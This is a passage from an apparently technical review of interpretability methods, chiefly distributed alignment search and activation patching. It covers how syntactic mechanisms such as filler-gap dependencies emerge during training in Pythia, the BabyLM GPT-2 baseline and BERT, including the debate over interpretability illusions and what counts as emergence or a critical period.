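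With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction midway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. However, the swap leaves the third unit unchanged. It produces this output because variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, activates the second unit, which is otherwise dormant.

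Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They first ran DAS on the MLP neurons of layer 8 to find a direction for the order of the names. Earlier circuit analysis had found that these neurons contribute little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect the output. They then ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8.

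The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no effect on the three main heads that copy the name.

| Part of the activation swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
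| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which normally has no influence on the output, and swapping the whole layer had no useful effect. In the residual stream, the direction worked almost as well without its disconnected part. The researchers tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, so memorised training examples cannot explain the difference. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

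In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them developed. They reject the word "illusion" and say these directions reflect how networks distribute information. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

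They apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the input to the output. When they remove its disconnected part, swapping gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. But the remaining vector is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, makes the swap give 5 again. The misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because only one direction in this network reaches the output, so the example is too simple to show whether the test is sound.

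Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream in their own replication. They interpret the lower figure as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component that removes half of the preference is still important, since three such components together would reverse it.

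Wu and colleagues also object to measuring effects as a percentage of the original preference. If two names share all the probability and an intervention lowers the correct name's share from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes half of the preference but barely changes the probabilities. ODDS avoids this problem because it would be only 0.01 in this case.

For research on how grammar develops, whether the model normally uses the direction matters more than whether the effect is called an "illusion". A direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway is poor evidence that training has built a mechanism there. Both groups found that intervening in the residual stream had a large effect, while intervening in the MLP changed the model's answers little. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream.

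### Alignment maps that are too flexible

DAS can swap information only along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allow any reversible transformation of the activations, however complicated, before the swap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, any network that solves a task perfectly can then be matched to any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that the activations in every layer preserve all the information in the input. Finding a match would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

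Their experiments show that this is also a problem in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences like those about Mary and John, and trained neural networks to serve as the transformation. The most complex transformations reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer transformation matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. A curve drawn with this method would be flat and would not show the learning.

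Linear maps worked better, with accuracy that rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues also found that their trained maps failed on names absent from the training sentences.

### Objections that apply to one-dimensional DAS

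The proof by Sutter and colleagues does not cover one-dimensional DAS, which is linear and swaps a single number. Its flexibility is still a problem, though a milder one, as CausalGym's control tasks and untrained models show. It may also fit particular words, since Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training sentences contain only a few names. Test sentences should therefore use different words from the training sentences.

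Restricting DAS to one dimension does not prevent misleading directions, since Makelov and colleagues found theirs with one-dimensional DAS. The location of the intervention offers more protection. CausalGym intervenes on the residual stream, and Desai and Nair's directions have the same dimension as the model's embeddings, so they cannot lie in the wider layer of MLP neurons. Makelov and colleagues also supported their residual-stream direction with evidence that an ODDS score alone does not provide. They showed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on the position of the repeated name write to this direction, and that it closely resembles the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

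A successful swap also does not establish what the direction represents. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many different algorithms can match the same network. Geiger and colleagues encountered this problem in a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence followed from another. DAS found what looked like a perfect representation of whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search then split it almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, which showed that the model had stored the words themselves and DAS had made them look like a relation.

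A direction that seems to represent the presence of a filler might represent only the word "who". Swapping it between wh-questions cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every source sentence with an animate filler contains "who". A better test is to learn the direction from wh-questions and apply it to topicalized sentences, where the filler is an ordinary noun phrase.

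## The filler-gap study of a BabyLM model

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports transfer tests of this kind on Pythia models. If a direction learned from one construction also shifts the model's prediction from an object to a gap in another, the two constructions probably share part of a mechanism. Desai and Nair ran a similar test on the BabyLM baseline, which learned from far less text, and repeated it at successive checkpoints.

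### Transfer between constructions in Pythia

Boguraev and colleagues tested seven constructions, treating embedded questions after "know" and after "wonder" as separate constructions. They also counted how often each type occurs in 16,622 sentences from the web.

| Construction | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive relative clause | "The boy who the man liked was" | 504 |
| Embedded wh-question | "I know who the man liked." | 308 |
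| Matrix wh-question | "Who did the man like?" | 82 |
| Cleft | "It was the boy that the man liked." | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | "Who the man liked was" | 6 |
| Topicalization | "Actually, the boy the man liked." | 6 |

Each sentence has a partner without a filler. "I know who the man liked" can end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Some fillers are animate and others are inanimate, as in "I know what the man built". In half of the templates, the gap is in a second, lower clause. The researchers got similar results from Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. The figures below are for the smallest.

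The study included two controls to check that the directions were specific to filler-gap dependencies. The first was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The second used the same continuations, a full stop or "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. A direction that only made the model end the sentence should also work on this second control.

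In the first experiment, the researchers trained each direction on all the constructions except one and then tested it on every construction. Even on the one left out, the effect was larger than on either control at every position in one-clause sentences, from the filler to the verb. They then fitted a regression to the maximum ODDS across layers. Its coefficients imply these averages:

| Test sentences | At the filler | At the verb |
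|---|---|---|
| Construction in training set, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training set, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Changing animacy reduced the effect more than changing the construction did. At the verb, changing animacy reduced it by about 4 points, while leaving the construction out of training made no statistically significant difference. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human language processing, where people are more likely to reuse the structure of a sentence they have heard if the new sentence shares words with it. In these templates, however, animacy also determines the filler, "who" or "what", and the competing continuation, "him" or "it". Part of the reduction may therefore come from DAS fitting its direction to particular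 words.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained each direction on a single construction and drew the results as a network, with arrows for strong transfer. They expected frequent constructions to be sources, with many outgoing arrows, and rare ones to be sinks, with many incoming arrows. They reasoned that a model can build a robust mechanism for a construction that is common in its training data and reuse that mechanism for similar but rare constructions.

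Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, but topicalization, one of the two rarest, received surprisingly little. The link between frequency and outgoing transfer was weak, and relative clauses, although the most frequent construction, transferred little to the others.

Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by linguistic similarity. They classify topicalization as the only construction whose filler is a full phrase, and relative clauses as the only one embedded under a noun. A second regression supports the general idea, since ODDS at the verb was about 4 points higher when both constructions were embedded under the same kind of phrase. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the exceptions, and seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of similarity and frequency with much confidence.

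Transfer across clause boundaries was also limited. Directions learned from one-clause sentences lost much of their effect at the first verb of sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", then recovered some of it by the second verb.

### Design and hypotheses

Desai and Nair chose two constructions that differ greatly in frequency, matrix wh-questions and topicalization. They tested the GPT-2 small baseline at its 19 checkpoints from 1 million to 100 million words of training, intervening at six positions in the template: the prefix, the filler, the auxiliary or complementizer, the article, the subject noun and the verb.

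They generated the sentences from 50 animate subject nouns, 30 transitive verbs, seven auxiliaries such as "did" and "will", and 25 opening adverbs such as "actually" and "frankly". Every item is a single token for the model and occurs in the BabyLM corpus. For each type of filler, animate or inanimate, these lists give about 21,000 different pairs for wh-questions and 1,875,000 for topicalization. Topicalization gives more pairs because its sentences vary in both the adverb and the filler, whereas wh-questions always begin with "who" for animate fillers and "what" for inanimate ones.

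Desai and Nair trained DAS on either wh-questions or topicalization, then tested it on new sentences of the same type or on sentences of the other type, which gave four combinations. They repeated each experiment with at least six intervention seeds, which change how DAS is initialized and which sentences it samples. All the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run.

The default settings in Boguraev and colleagues' code, 16 updates of 25 pairs, did not train the directions long enough on this model. Desai and Nair tried other settings at the 100-million checkpoint and found that ODDS levelled off at about 2,000 training pairs, five times the default. The score therefore depends on how long DAS trains as well as on what the model has learned. This is another reason for caution about their thresholds, because CausalGym used only 400 training pairs per task.

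One of the study's three hypotheses, "misaligned emergence", was that the model would acquire a transferable mechanism by the 100-million checkpoint but show no strong effect before 10 million, and would therefore need more language than children do.

Desai and Nair's "construction-specificity" hypothesis was that directions would work better on the construction they came from than on the other, and better when animacy matched. They based it partly on the retraining experiments by Howitt and colleagues.

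The "frequency modulation" hypothesis was that transfer would be stronger from wh-questions to topicalization than in the opposite direction. A model's training data contains many wh-questions, so the model should develop a mechanism for them first and then reuse it for topicalization.

### Results up to the 100-million checkpoint

The maximum ODDS rose from about 0.8 at 1 million to about 3 at 10 million, and passed 8 from around 50 million. At 100 million, the averages were:

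| DAS trained on | Tested on wh-questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Wh-questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The first hypothesis held under Desai and Nair's own thresholds, since 3 is well below 8. Their account of the 10-million checkpoint is less consistent, because a value of 3 counts as emerging structure under the same thresholds, but their discussion describes the effects at this point as weak, if present at all. The thresholds alone do not settle whether the rising scores show a mechanism emerging.

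It is also unclear which position in the sentence these values come from. Desai and Nair define the maximum as the highest value across layers at a given position, but also describe it as the value at the best combination of layer and position. The difference could be large, since the average in the Pythia regression was 9.1 at the verb and 1.9 at the filler.

As the second hypothesis predicted, a direction had a larger effect on the construction it came from than on the other one. Desai and Nair report an average advantage of 1.33 points across all 19 checkpoints, including early ones where every effect was small. At 100 million, the two within-construction values average 10.2 and the two transfer values average 7.0. The advantage at the end of this period was therefore about 3.2 points, more than twice the reported average, although about 69% of the effect still transferred.

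Matching animacy also helped, by an average of 0.67 points according to the text. The table gives an estimate of 0.68 but labels it a comparison of animate with inanimate items, which would test whether animate sentences produce larger effects rather than whether matching animacy helps. The test statistics also differ (4.86 in the text and 8.6 in the table), so these may be two separate comparisons with similar results. A graph of matched and mismatched conditions supports the animacy effect more clearly, showing what Desai and Nair describe as a consistent gap across training.

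### Why transfer ran against the frequency hypothesis

The third hypothesis failed. Transfer from topicalization to wh-questions was stronger than transfer in the opposite direction, by 0.57 points on average across training and by 1.61 points at the 100-million checkpoint.

The greater ease of influencing wh-questions does not fully explain the difference. Following Boguraev and colleagues, we can divide each transfer effect by the direction's effect on the construction it came from. By this measure, directions from topicalization kept 80% of their effect when applied to wh-questions, while directions from wh-questions kept 59% when applied to topicalization.

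Desai and Nair suggest that the model develops a specialised representation of wh-questions because it sees so many of them, but sees too little topicalization to develop one for that. It may instead process topicalized sentences with a more general mechanism, in which case a direction learned from them would also work on wh-questions. Frequency still matters in this explanation, but its effect is the opposite of what was expected.

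The training sentences could explain the asymmetry more simply. The filler in animate wh-questions is always "who", so a direction that DAS learns from them can depend partly on that word. Topicalized fillers vary from one sentence to the next, which favours a direction that works for many fillers. Such a direction should transfer better even if the model's representations of the two constructions are equally general. To test this, one could restrict topicalization to a single filler during DAS training, or use more varied wh-phrases such as "which author", and see whether the asymmetry disappears.

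Another difficulty is that the example "Actually, the book the author read" is ambiguous. Without a comma after "book", it could begin "Actually, the book the author read was long", in which "the author read" is a relative clause. A model reading from left to right cannot tell which construction it is reading, and "read" needs no further object in either case. The model might therefore process topicalized test sentences using what it has learned from relative clauses, which are common. It would still be using a filler-gap mechanism, but the test would no longer compare a frequent construction with a rare one.

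The earlier study also gave less support to the hypothesis than Desai and Nair suggest. They describe topicalization as a strong candidate for a sink, but Boguraev and colleagues found that it received surprisingly little transfer for such a rare construction. The low transfer into topicalization (6.21) fits that finding. The good transfer out of topicalization is more surprising, because Desai and Nair cite its low outgoing transfer in Pythia.

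Frequency may still affect how quickly a mechanism develops. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) followed filler-gap constructions through six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using activation patching, which needs no trained direction. The effects in the residual stream were close to their final level by step 4,000 for embedded wh-questions, but still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer. Both constructions ended up using the same mechanism. The mechanism can thus develop earlier for a frequent construction without making that construction a better source of transfer.

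### Training beyond the first epoch

Desai and Nair extended the analysis to the nine later checkpoints, up to 1,000 million, as the model repeated its corpus. In the caption to their graph of all four conditions, they describe continued improvement, with a plateau beginning around 500 to 700 million. In the appendix text, they write that transfer between constructions levels off after 100 million. Both can be right if the later gains came mainly from tests within a construction, where results remained stronger than for transfer.

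Their statements about the asymmetry are harder to reconcile. In the results section, they write that the advantage of topicalization as a source "does not persist", and that the two kinds of transfer have similar effects after more training. In the appendix, they likewise describe results that begin to overlap and inconclusive evidence on the frequency hypothesis. But in the caption of the graph of this comparison, they write that the asymmetry "persists and slightly increases at later checkpoints".

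That graph plots transfer from wh-questions to topicalization divided by transfer in the other direction. A ratio of 1 means equal transfer, and a ratio below 1 means topicalization is the better source. At 100 million the ratio is 6.21 / 7.82, or 0.79. If it later rose towards 1, the asymmetry would be shrinking even though the line was going up. The caption may therefore describe an increase in the ratio as an increase in the asymmetry, which would make the text correct. But Desai and Nair give no numbers for the later checkpoints in the text, so this is a guess.

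The statistical model covers only the first 19 checkpoints and estimates a single difference between the two directions of transfer for all of them, so it cannot show whether that difference grew or shrank during training. The estimate of 0.57 shows that topicalization was the better source on average, but not that it was better at every checkpoint or that its advantage would last.

### Shared or construction-specific?

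Desai and Nair say they found evidence for "shared, yet item-sensitive mechanisms". In the discussion, they write both that the model learns a shared representation and that it learns item-specific and construction-specific representations instead of a single general one. Whether these statements conflict depends on how much the mechanisms for two constructions must overlap to count as shared.

The transfer results are good evidence that a direction learned from wh-questions does more than detect "who" or produce question marks. Topicalized sentences contain neither, yet the effect on them was 6.21, which in natural logarithms is a shift in the odds by a factor of about 500.

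However, the direction might represent something broader than a filler-gap dependency, such as whether the sentence can end, because the alternative to an object in both constructions is a punctuation mark. Desai and Nair acknowledge punctuation as a possible confound and call for more complex materials. They attribute the problem to extracting representations from full stops and question marks, but the last of their six positions is the verb. The marks appear only as predictions, so the concern is about what DAS learns to predict.

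Boguraev and colleagues address this in Pythia with a control that uses transitive and intransitive verbs. Directions learned from filler-gap sentences transferred poorly to the control. Desai and Nair report no equivalent control for the BabyLM model. They could also replace the punctuation with a word such as "yesterday", which can follow a gap but does not end the sentence.

Evidence from larger models suggests that punctuation is not the whole explanation. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions for three grammatical patterns, including filler-gap dependencies, in models with about 1 to 3.4 billion weights. They tested the directions on grammatical continuations different from those used to learn them. Transfer remained broadly above the controls, both within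 and between languages. A model as small as the BabyLM baseline might still depend more on particular continuations.

The gap between transfer and within-construction effects does not by itself show that the model uses separate mechanisms. DAS chooses the direction that works best on its training sentences, so the effect will probably be smaller on other kinds of sentences even if the model uses the same mechanism for both. Attributing the gap to the change of construction would require knowing how much the effect shrinks when only the vocabulary changes.

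Kumon and Yanaka tested the effect of vocabulary in Pythia, using sentences generated from 4,275 words. They trained one-dimensional DAS on all their filler-gap constructions except one, then tested it on the one left out, using both words from the training vocabulary and new words. DAS generalised poorly to the new words, while activation patching gave consistent results on both sets. They conclude that DAS had probably overfitted its training sentences. Desai and Nair used more training pairs, but with only 30 verbs and 50 subject nouns, and they report no test on separate vocabulary. Some of the 3.2-point gap at the 100-million checkpoint could therefore come from DAS fitting particular words. The test with new continuations in multilingual models only partly answers this objection, because it changed the words the model had to predict but not the critical context.

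Activation patching gives clearer evidence of a shared mechanism, at least in Pythia. Kumon and Yanaka found that the same middle-layer attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions they tested. They found no comparable mechanism across constructions for negative polarity items, so the method does not always show sharing. Two constructions could use the same heads yet produce somewhat different directions in the residual stream, so incomplete transfer with DAS does not rule out a shared mechanism.

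The shared heads may not be specific to filler-gap dependencies either, and may help with several kinds of long-distance dependency. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the heads' output, the scores of the model they studied on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences generally rose, or held steady where they were already high. The model also improved on subject-verb agreement when a phrase or relative clause came between subject and verb. Nobody has yet shown whether the BabyLM model has similar heads.

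Desai and Nair list other limits of their study. They tested only English and a model that learned from text alone, and they used a one-dimensional method that may miss part of a more complex representation. They also tested only whether adding a filler makes the model expect a gap, and did not include islands.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) show how to use DAS to study islands. They chose coordinated verb phrases, which often behave as islands, but to varying degrees. English speakers generally accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what she hates art and loves" much worse. Across 25 models, the correlation between human ratings and the models' wh-licensing scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

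The researchers then learned directions from ordinary embedded wh-questions in three of these models, including GPT-2, and applied them to 33 coordinated phrases. They also trained a control on the same sentences with the labels reversed and subtracted its score, to remove effects due only to DAS's ability to distinguish the two kinds of sentence. The more strongly a model predicted a gap in a phrase, the larger the direction's effect tended to be. If the direction that transfers to topicalization in the BabyLM model represents a filler-gap dependency in the full grammatical sense, its effect should also weaken inside islands.

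## What it means for a mechanism to emerge

In the BabyLM model, the filler-gap effect that Desai and Nair measured was about 0.8 at the first checkpoint and more than 8 from around the 50-million-word checkpoint onward. One could say the mechanism emerged at the first checkpoint, where DAS already has some effect, at the checkpoint where the effect passes 8, or when the effect stops changing. These answers are compatible because researchers use "emerge" for at least five different things.

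| Sense of "emerge" | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| First detectable effect | A measurement finds an effect larger than its baseline for the first time |
| Crossing a threshold | A score passes a value that the researchers have chosen |
| Abrupt transition | A score changes much faster in a short part of training than before or after it |
| Critical period | The model acquires the mechanism fully only if it has the relevant experience early enough |
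| Settling into a final form | The components that do the work stop changing |

Evidence that a mechanism has emerged in one sense is often poor evidence that it has emerged in another. For example, a mechanism that crosses a threshold at a definite checkpoint may have grown slowly, and one that appears suddenly may keep changing for the rest of training.

### The first detectable effect

When an effect is first detected depends heavily on the measuring method. Arora and colleagues found that DAS has some effect even on an untrained model, so the first checkpoint with any effect is not a useful marker of when a mechanism emerges.

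It is more useful to say that a mechanism emerges at the first checkpoint whose score is clearly above the untrained model's. Suppose DAS scores between 0.4 and 0.9 on an untrained network, depending on the intervention seed. A score of 0.8 after a little training would be no evidence of learning, while a score of 3 would be good evidence. A method with a lower baseline might detect the same mechanism earlier.

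The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely we can date a mechanism's emergence. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so an effect first observed at step 1,000 could have begun at any point in the billion tokens between them.

### Crossing a threshold

Thresholds give definite dates, but they can make steady growth look sudden. Yao and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, which has 1 billion weights, and in ten pretraining runs of the 410-million-weight version. They counted a minimal pair as correct only if the model preferred "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of pairs right because it preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%.

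An invented example shows how accuracy could jump without any sudden change inside the model. Suppose a model favours "is" over "are" by 2 units of log odds in every sentence, and the number of the subject shifts this preference up or down by an amount d. When d is 1.5, the preference for "is" is 3.5 after a singular subject and 0.5 after a plural one, so the model chooses "is" both times and fails the pair. When d reaches 2.5, the preferences are 4.5 and −0.5, and the model passes. Accuracy has gone from 0% to 100%, although d has grown by only two thirds.

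Models can also fall back below a threshold. Pythia-1b scored 99.0% on subject-verb agreement at step 2,000 but 94.8% at the end of training, so by a 95% criterion it acquired agreement and later lost it. Yet its average preference for the correct verb, in log odds, rose from 3.21 to 3.48 over the same period. The errors at the end of training all involved a noun between the subject and the verb that differed in number from the subject, so the model may have become more sensitive to such nouns.

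### Assembly in stages

A single score also doesn't show where in the sentence an effect occurs. In two case studies, Arora and colleagues mapped the effect of DAS at every layer and position of Pythia-1b as it trained. One used the filler-gap sentences described earlier, such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". The other used negative polarity items such as "any", which can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". If the sentence begins with "The" instead of "No", it needs a word such as "some".

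In the polarity sentence, the finished model moves information about negation from "No" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers, and then to the final word, "landed", in the later layers, where it affects the prediction of "any". The model learned these steps at different points in training.

| Training step | Tokens processed | Polarity items | Filler-gap dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
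| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Effects at the first word, in all layers but the last, and at the main verb | |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | "Has" becomes important in the middle layers, and the effect at the first word shrinks back to the early layers | Effects at the filler, the "the" after it and the last word |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | "That" becomes an additional stop | |
| After 10,000 | More than 21 billion | | The main verb, "forged", becomes an additional stop |

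In both cases the model first learned to send the information more or less directly from the word that differs to the end of the sentence, and added intermediate stops later. The filler-gap mechanism therefore dates to step 2,000 if a causal effect of the filler is enough to count, but to after step 10,000 if the mechanism must use the same route as in the finished model.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. Their maps are good evidence of the order in which positions became involved, but weaker evidence that each became involved suddenly, because the checkpoints are a thousand steps apart. An effect that grew steadily between two checkpoints would be missing from one map and fully present in the next. Both case studies also come from a single pretraining run.

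### Abrupt transitions

The best evidence for a sudden change comes from BERT, a different kind of model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides of them. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT and tracked a property they call syntactic attention structure. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. One may attend from a noun to its adjective, and another from an object to its verb. The researchers used these heads to guess which word each word in a sentence depends on, and measured how often the guess matched a standard grammatical analysis.

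This score stayed low at first and then rose sharply within a brief window, at about the same time in all three pretraining runs. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The jump in attention structure came at the start of this fall. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

Chen and colleagues date each jump by finding the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a score f and an interval Δ, it is the step t that maximises:

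[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If the score is 10 at step 15,000, 12 at step 20,000 and 40 at step 25,000, the value at step 20,000 is (40 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 26. The formula picks out a point on every curve, even a smooth one, so it can date a transition but not show that one occurred.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the jumps depended on how they drew the graph. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many apparent leaps in ability to all-or-nothing scores, like the agreement accuracy in the example above. The jumps in BERT remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, and also when they plotted the results against the overall size of the weights instead of training steps.

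That attention structure came first does not prove that grammatical ability depends on it. Across pretraining runs, models with more of it were not better at grammar. To test the connection, the researchers changed the training penalty itself:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises the model for attending to a word's grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each version.

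| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty lasted throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred and the model did worse on grammar. This is stronger evidence than an intervention on a finished model, which can only show that the model now relies on a component, because the researchers prevented the structure from forming and observed how the model developed without it.

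Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support a more limited claim. A model without it still scored 67%, well above chance, and they accept that such a model can represent some of the necessary information in other ways. Rewarding the structure did not improve accuracy. Penalizing it may also do harm that has little to do with syntax, since a word's grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words near it.

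### Gradual growth

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a much smoother process in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*. They trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture, which the BabyLM baseline also uses, and saved a checkpoint each time the number of tokens seen doubled, from 1 million to 2,048 million.

Their measure, the syntactic sensitivity index, uses the minimal pairs in BLiMP. For each pair, they average the activations of a layer over each sentence and subtract the ungrammatical sentence's average from the grammatical one's. The result is a vector that represents how the layer responds to the error. They then compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

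index = (average similarity within one grammatical phenomenon) − (average similarity to other phenomena)

If the vectors for agreement errors have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other and 0.05 to those for other errors, the index is 0.25. A high value means that the layer responds consistently to agreement errors and differently to other errors.

The index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose steadily. The timing differed between grammatical phenomena. Ellipsis, as in "She can play the violin, and he can too", was the first to become distinct, mainly in the lower layers. Agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this book", developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers.

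Like a probe, the index does not establish a causal mechanism. Duan and colleagues tried to address this by switching off the neurons with the highest scores. This made grammatical sentences far harder for the model to predict, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. But such a large effect could mean that these neurons matter for prediction in general. The researchers did not report whether the model became worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

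These results do not contradict the sudden change in BERT, which had a different training task and changed after 2.6 billion tokens, later than the last checkpoint Duan and colleagues examined. Averaging also smooths out sudden changes, so if a dozen phenomena each jumped at a different time, their average would rise gradually.

A single circuit can develop suddenly on one measure and slowly on another. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the development of an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" the next time it reads "the". The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses this record to find what followed "the" last time.

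In the small model that Wang and colleagues studied, the attention pattern of the second kind of head changed mostly between about steps 9,000 and 17,500. But the connection between the two kinds of head, measured from the weights, had been strengthening since about step 2,000, so part of the mechanism was forming long before the attention pattern changed much.

### Critical periods and late exposure

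Duan and colleagues also describe a "critical period". They compared two models pretrained from different seeds and report that the index differed between them early in training, from 2 million to 16 million tokens, but converged afterwards. At the BabyLM rate of about 1.6 tokens per word, 16 million tokens is around 10 million words.

The evidence for convergence is thin. It comes from one pair of models, with only a few checkpoints in the early phase. The accompanying test gives an average normalised difference of −0.02 for the early phase and 0.19 for the late phase, which appears to show that the models grew further apart.

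They also report that the most sensitive neurons in the two models overlapped by only 1.49%, and conclude that the models reach similar competence through different internal circuits. But one could renumber all the neurons in a network without changing what it computes, so neuron 500 in one model has no reason to do the same job as neuron 500 in a separately trained one. Since the researchers selected about 5% of neurons in each model, chance would produce an overlap of a few per cent, and two models with identical circuits could easily have an overlap this low.

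Even solid evidence of convergence would not establish a critical period in the biological sense. According to the critical-period hypothesis, people acquire language easily in early life and less well later. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) separates the evidence into effects on learning a first language, learning a second language and forgetting a first language. People who have no first language in early childhood, such as some deaf people who encounter sign language late, do not become fully native-like. The later a person starts learning a second language, the harder it is to learn. People who lose contact with their first language after the critical period tend to keep it.

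All of this evidence compares learners who received language at different ages, whereas the models that Duan and colleagues compared received it on the same schedule. Two models might converge by 16 million tokens and still be fully able to learn a construction that first appears in their training data at 500 million. To test whether models lose this ability, researchers have to withhold some input, supply the same amount later and compare the results.

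In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) studied second-language learning in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They trained the models on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish, with six passes through each language's data. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, while others finished the first before beginning the second.

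The models showed neither of the human patterns the researchers tested for. Models that started training on English late did as well in English as those trained on it from the beginning, or better. Once training on the first language stopped, the models lost almost everything they had learned of it. Extending the training on each language to 48 passes did not prevent this loss.

Constantinescu and colleagues found both human patterns only when they made the models less able to change. After training on the first language, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from the values learned from that language. The models then kept more of the first language and learned the second less well. The researchers conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of learning, but they regard their results as only weak evidence that the human one is innate.

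The comparison is complicated because the models that started English late trained only on English at the end, while the others trained on both languages until the end. In a further condition, models continued training on the first language after English was introduced. GPT-2 learned English less well in this condition than when the first language was dropped, while RoBERTa learned it better, so the effect of the schedule depends partly on the type of model.

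*Lost but not erased* (2026) argues instead that a speech model whose ability to change stays constant can still show lasting effects of an early language, like those found in people adopted from abroad as children. On this view, later learning builds on early structure and fixes it in place, so the order of experience can produce critical-period effects without any biological change. The two findings are compatible, since a model may lose the ability to use a language but keep internal traces of it.

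Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a critical period for a grammatical mechanism. They penalised syntactic attention for a limited time. When they removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the usual jump came sooner and was larger, although the benefit to the finished model was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, the jump never came. Around step 6,000, the penalised models began to improve by another strategy, which the researchers argue then kept syntactic attention from developing. Removing the penalty during this changeover gave the worst results.

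Timing clearly mattered here, and Chen and colleagues describe the changeover as the end of a critical learning period. But the text was the same throughout, and the experiment delayed only the model's ability to respond to it in a particular way. It therefore doesn't show whether a model can still learn a construction it first encounters late in training.

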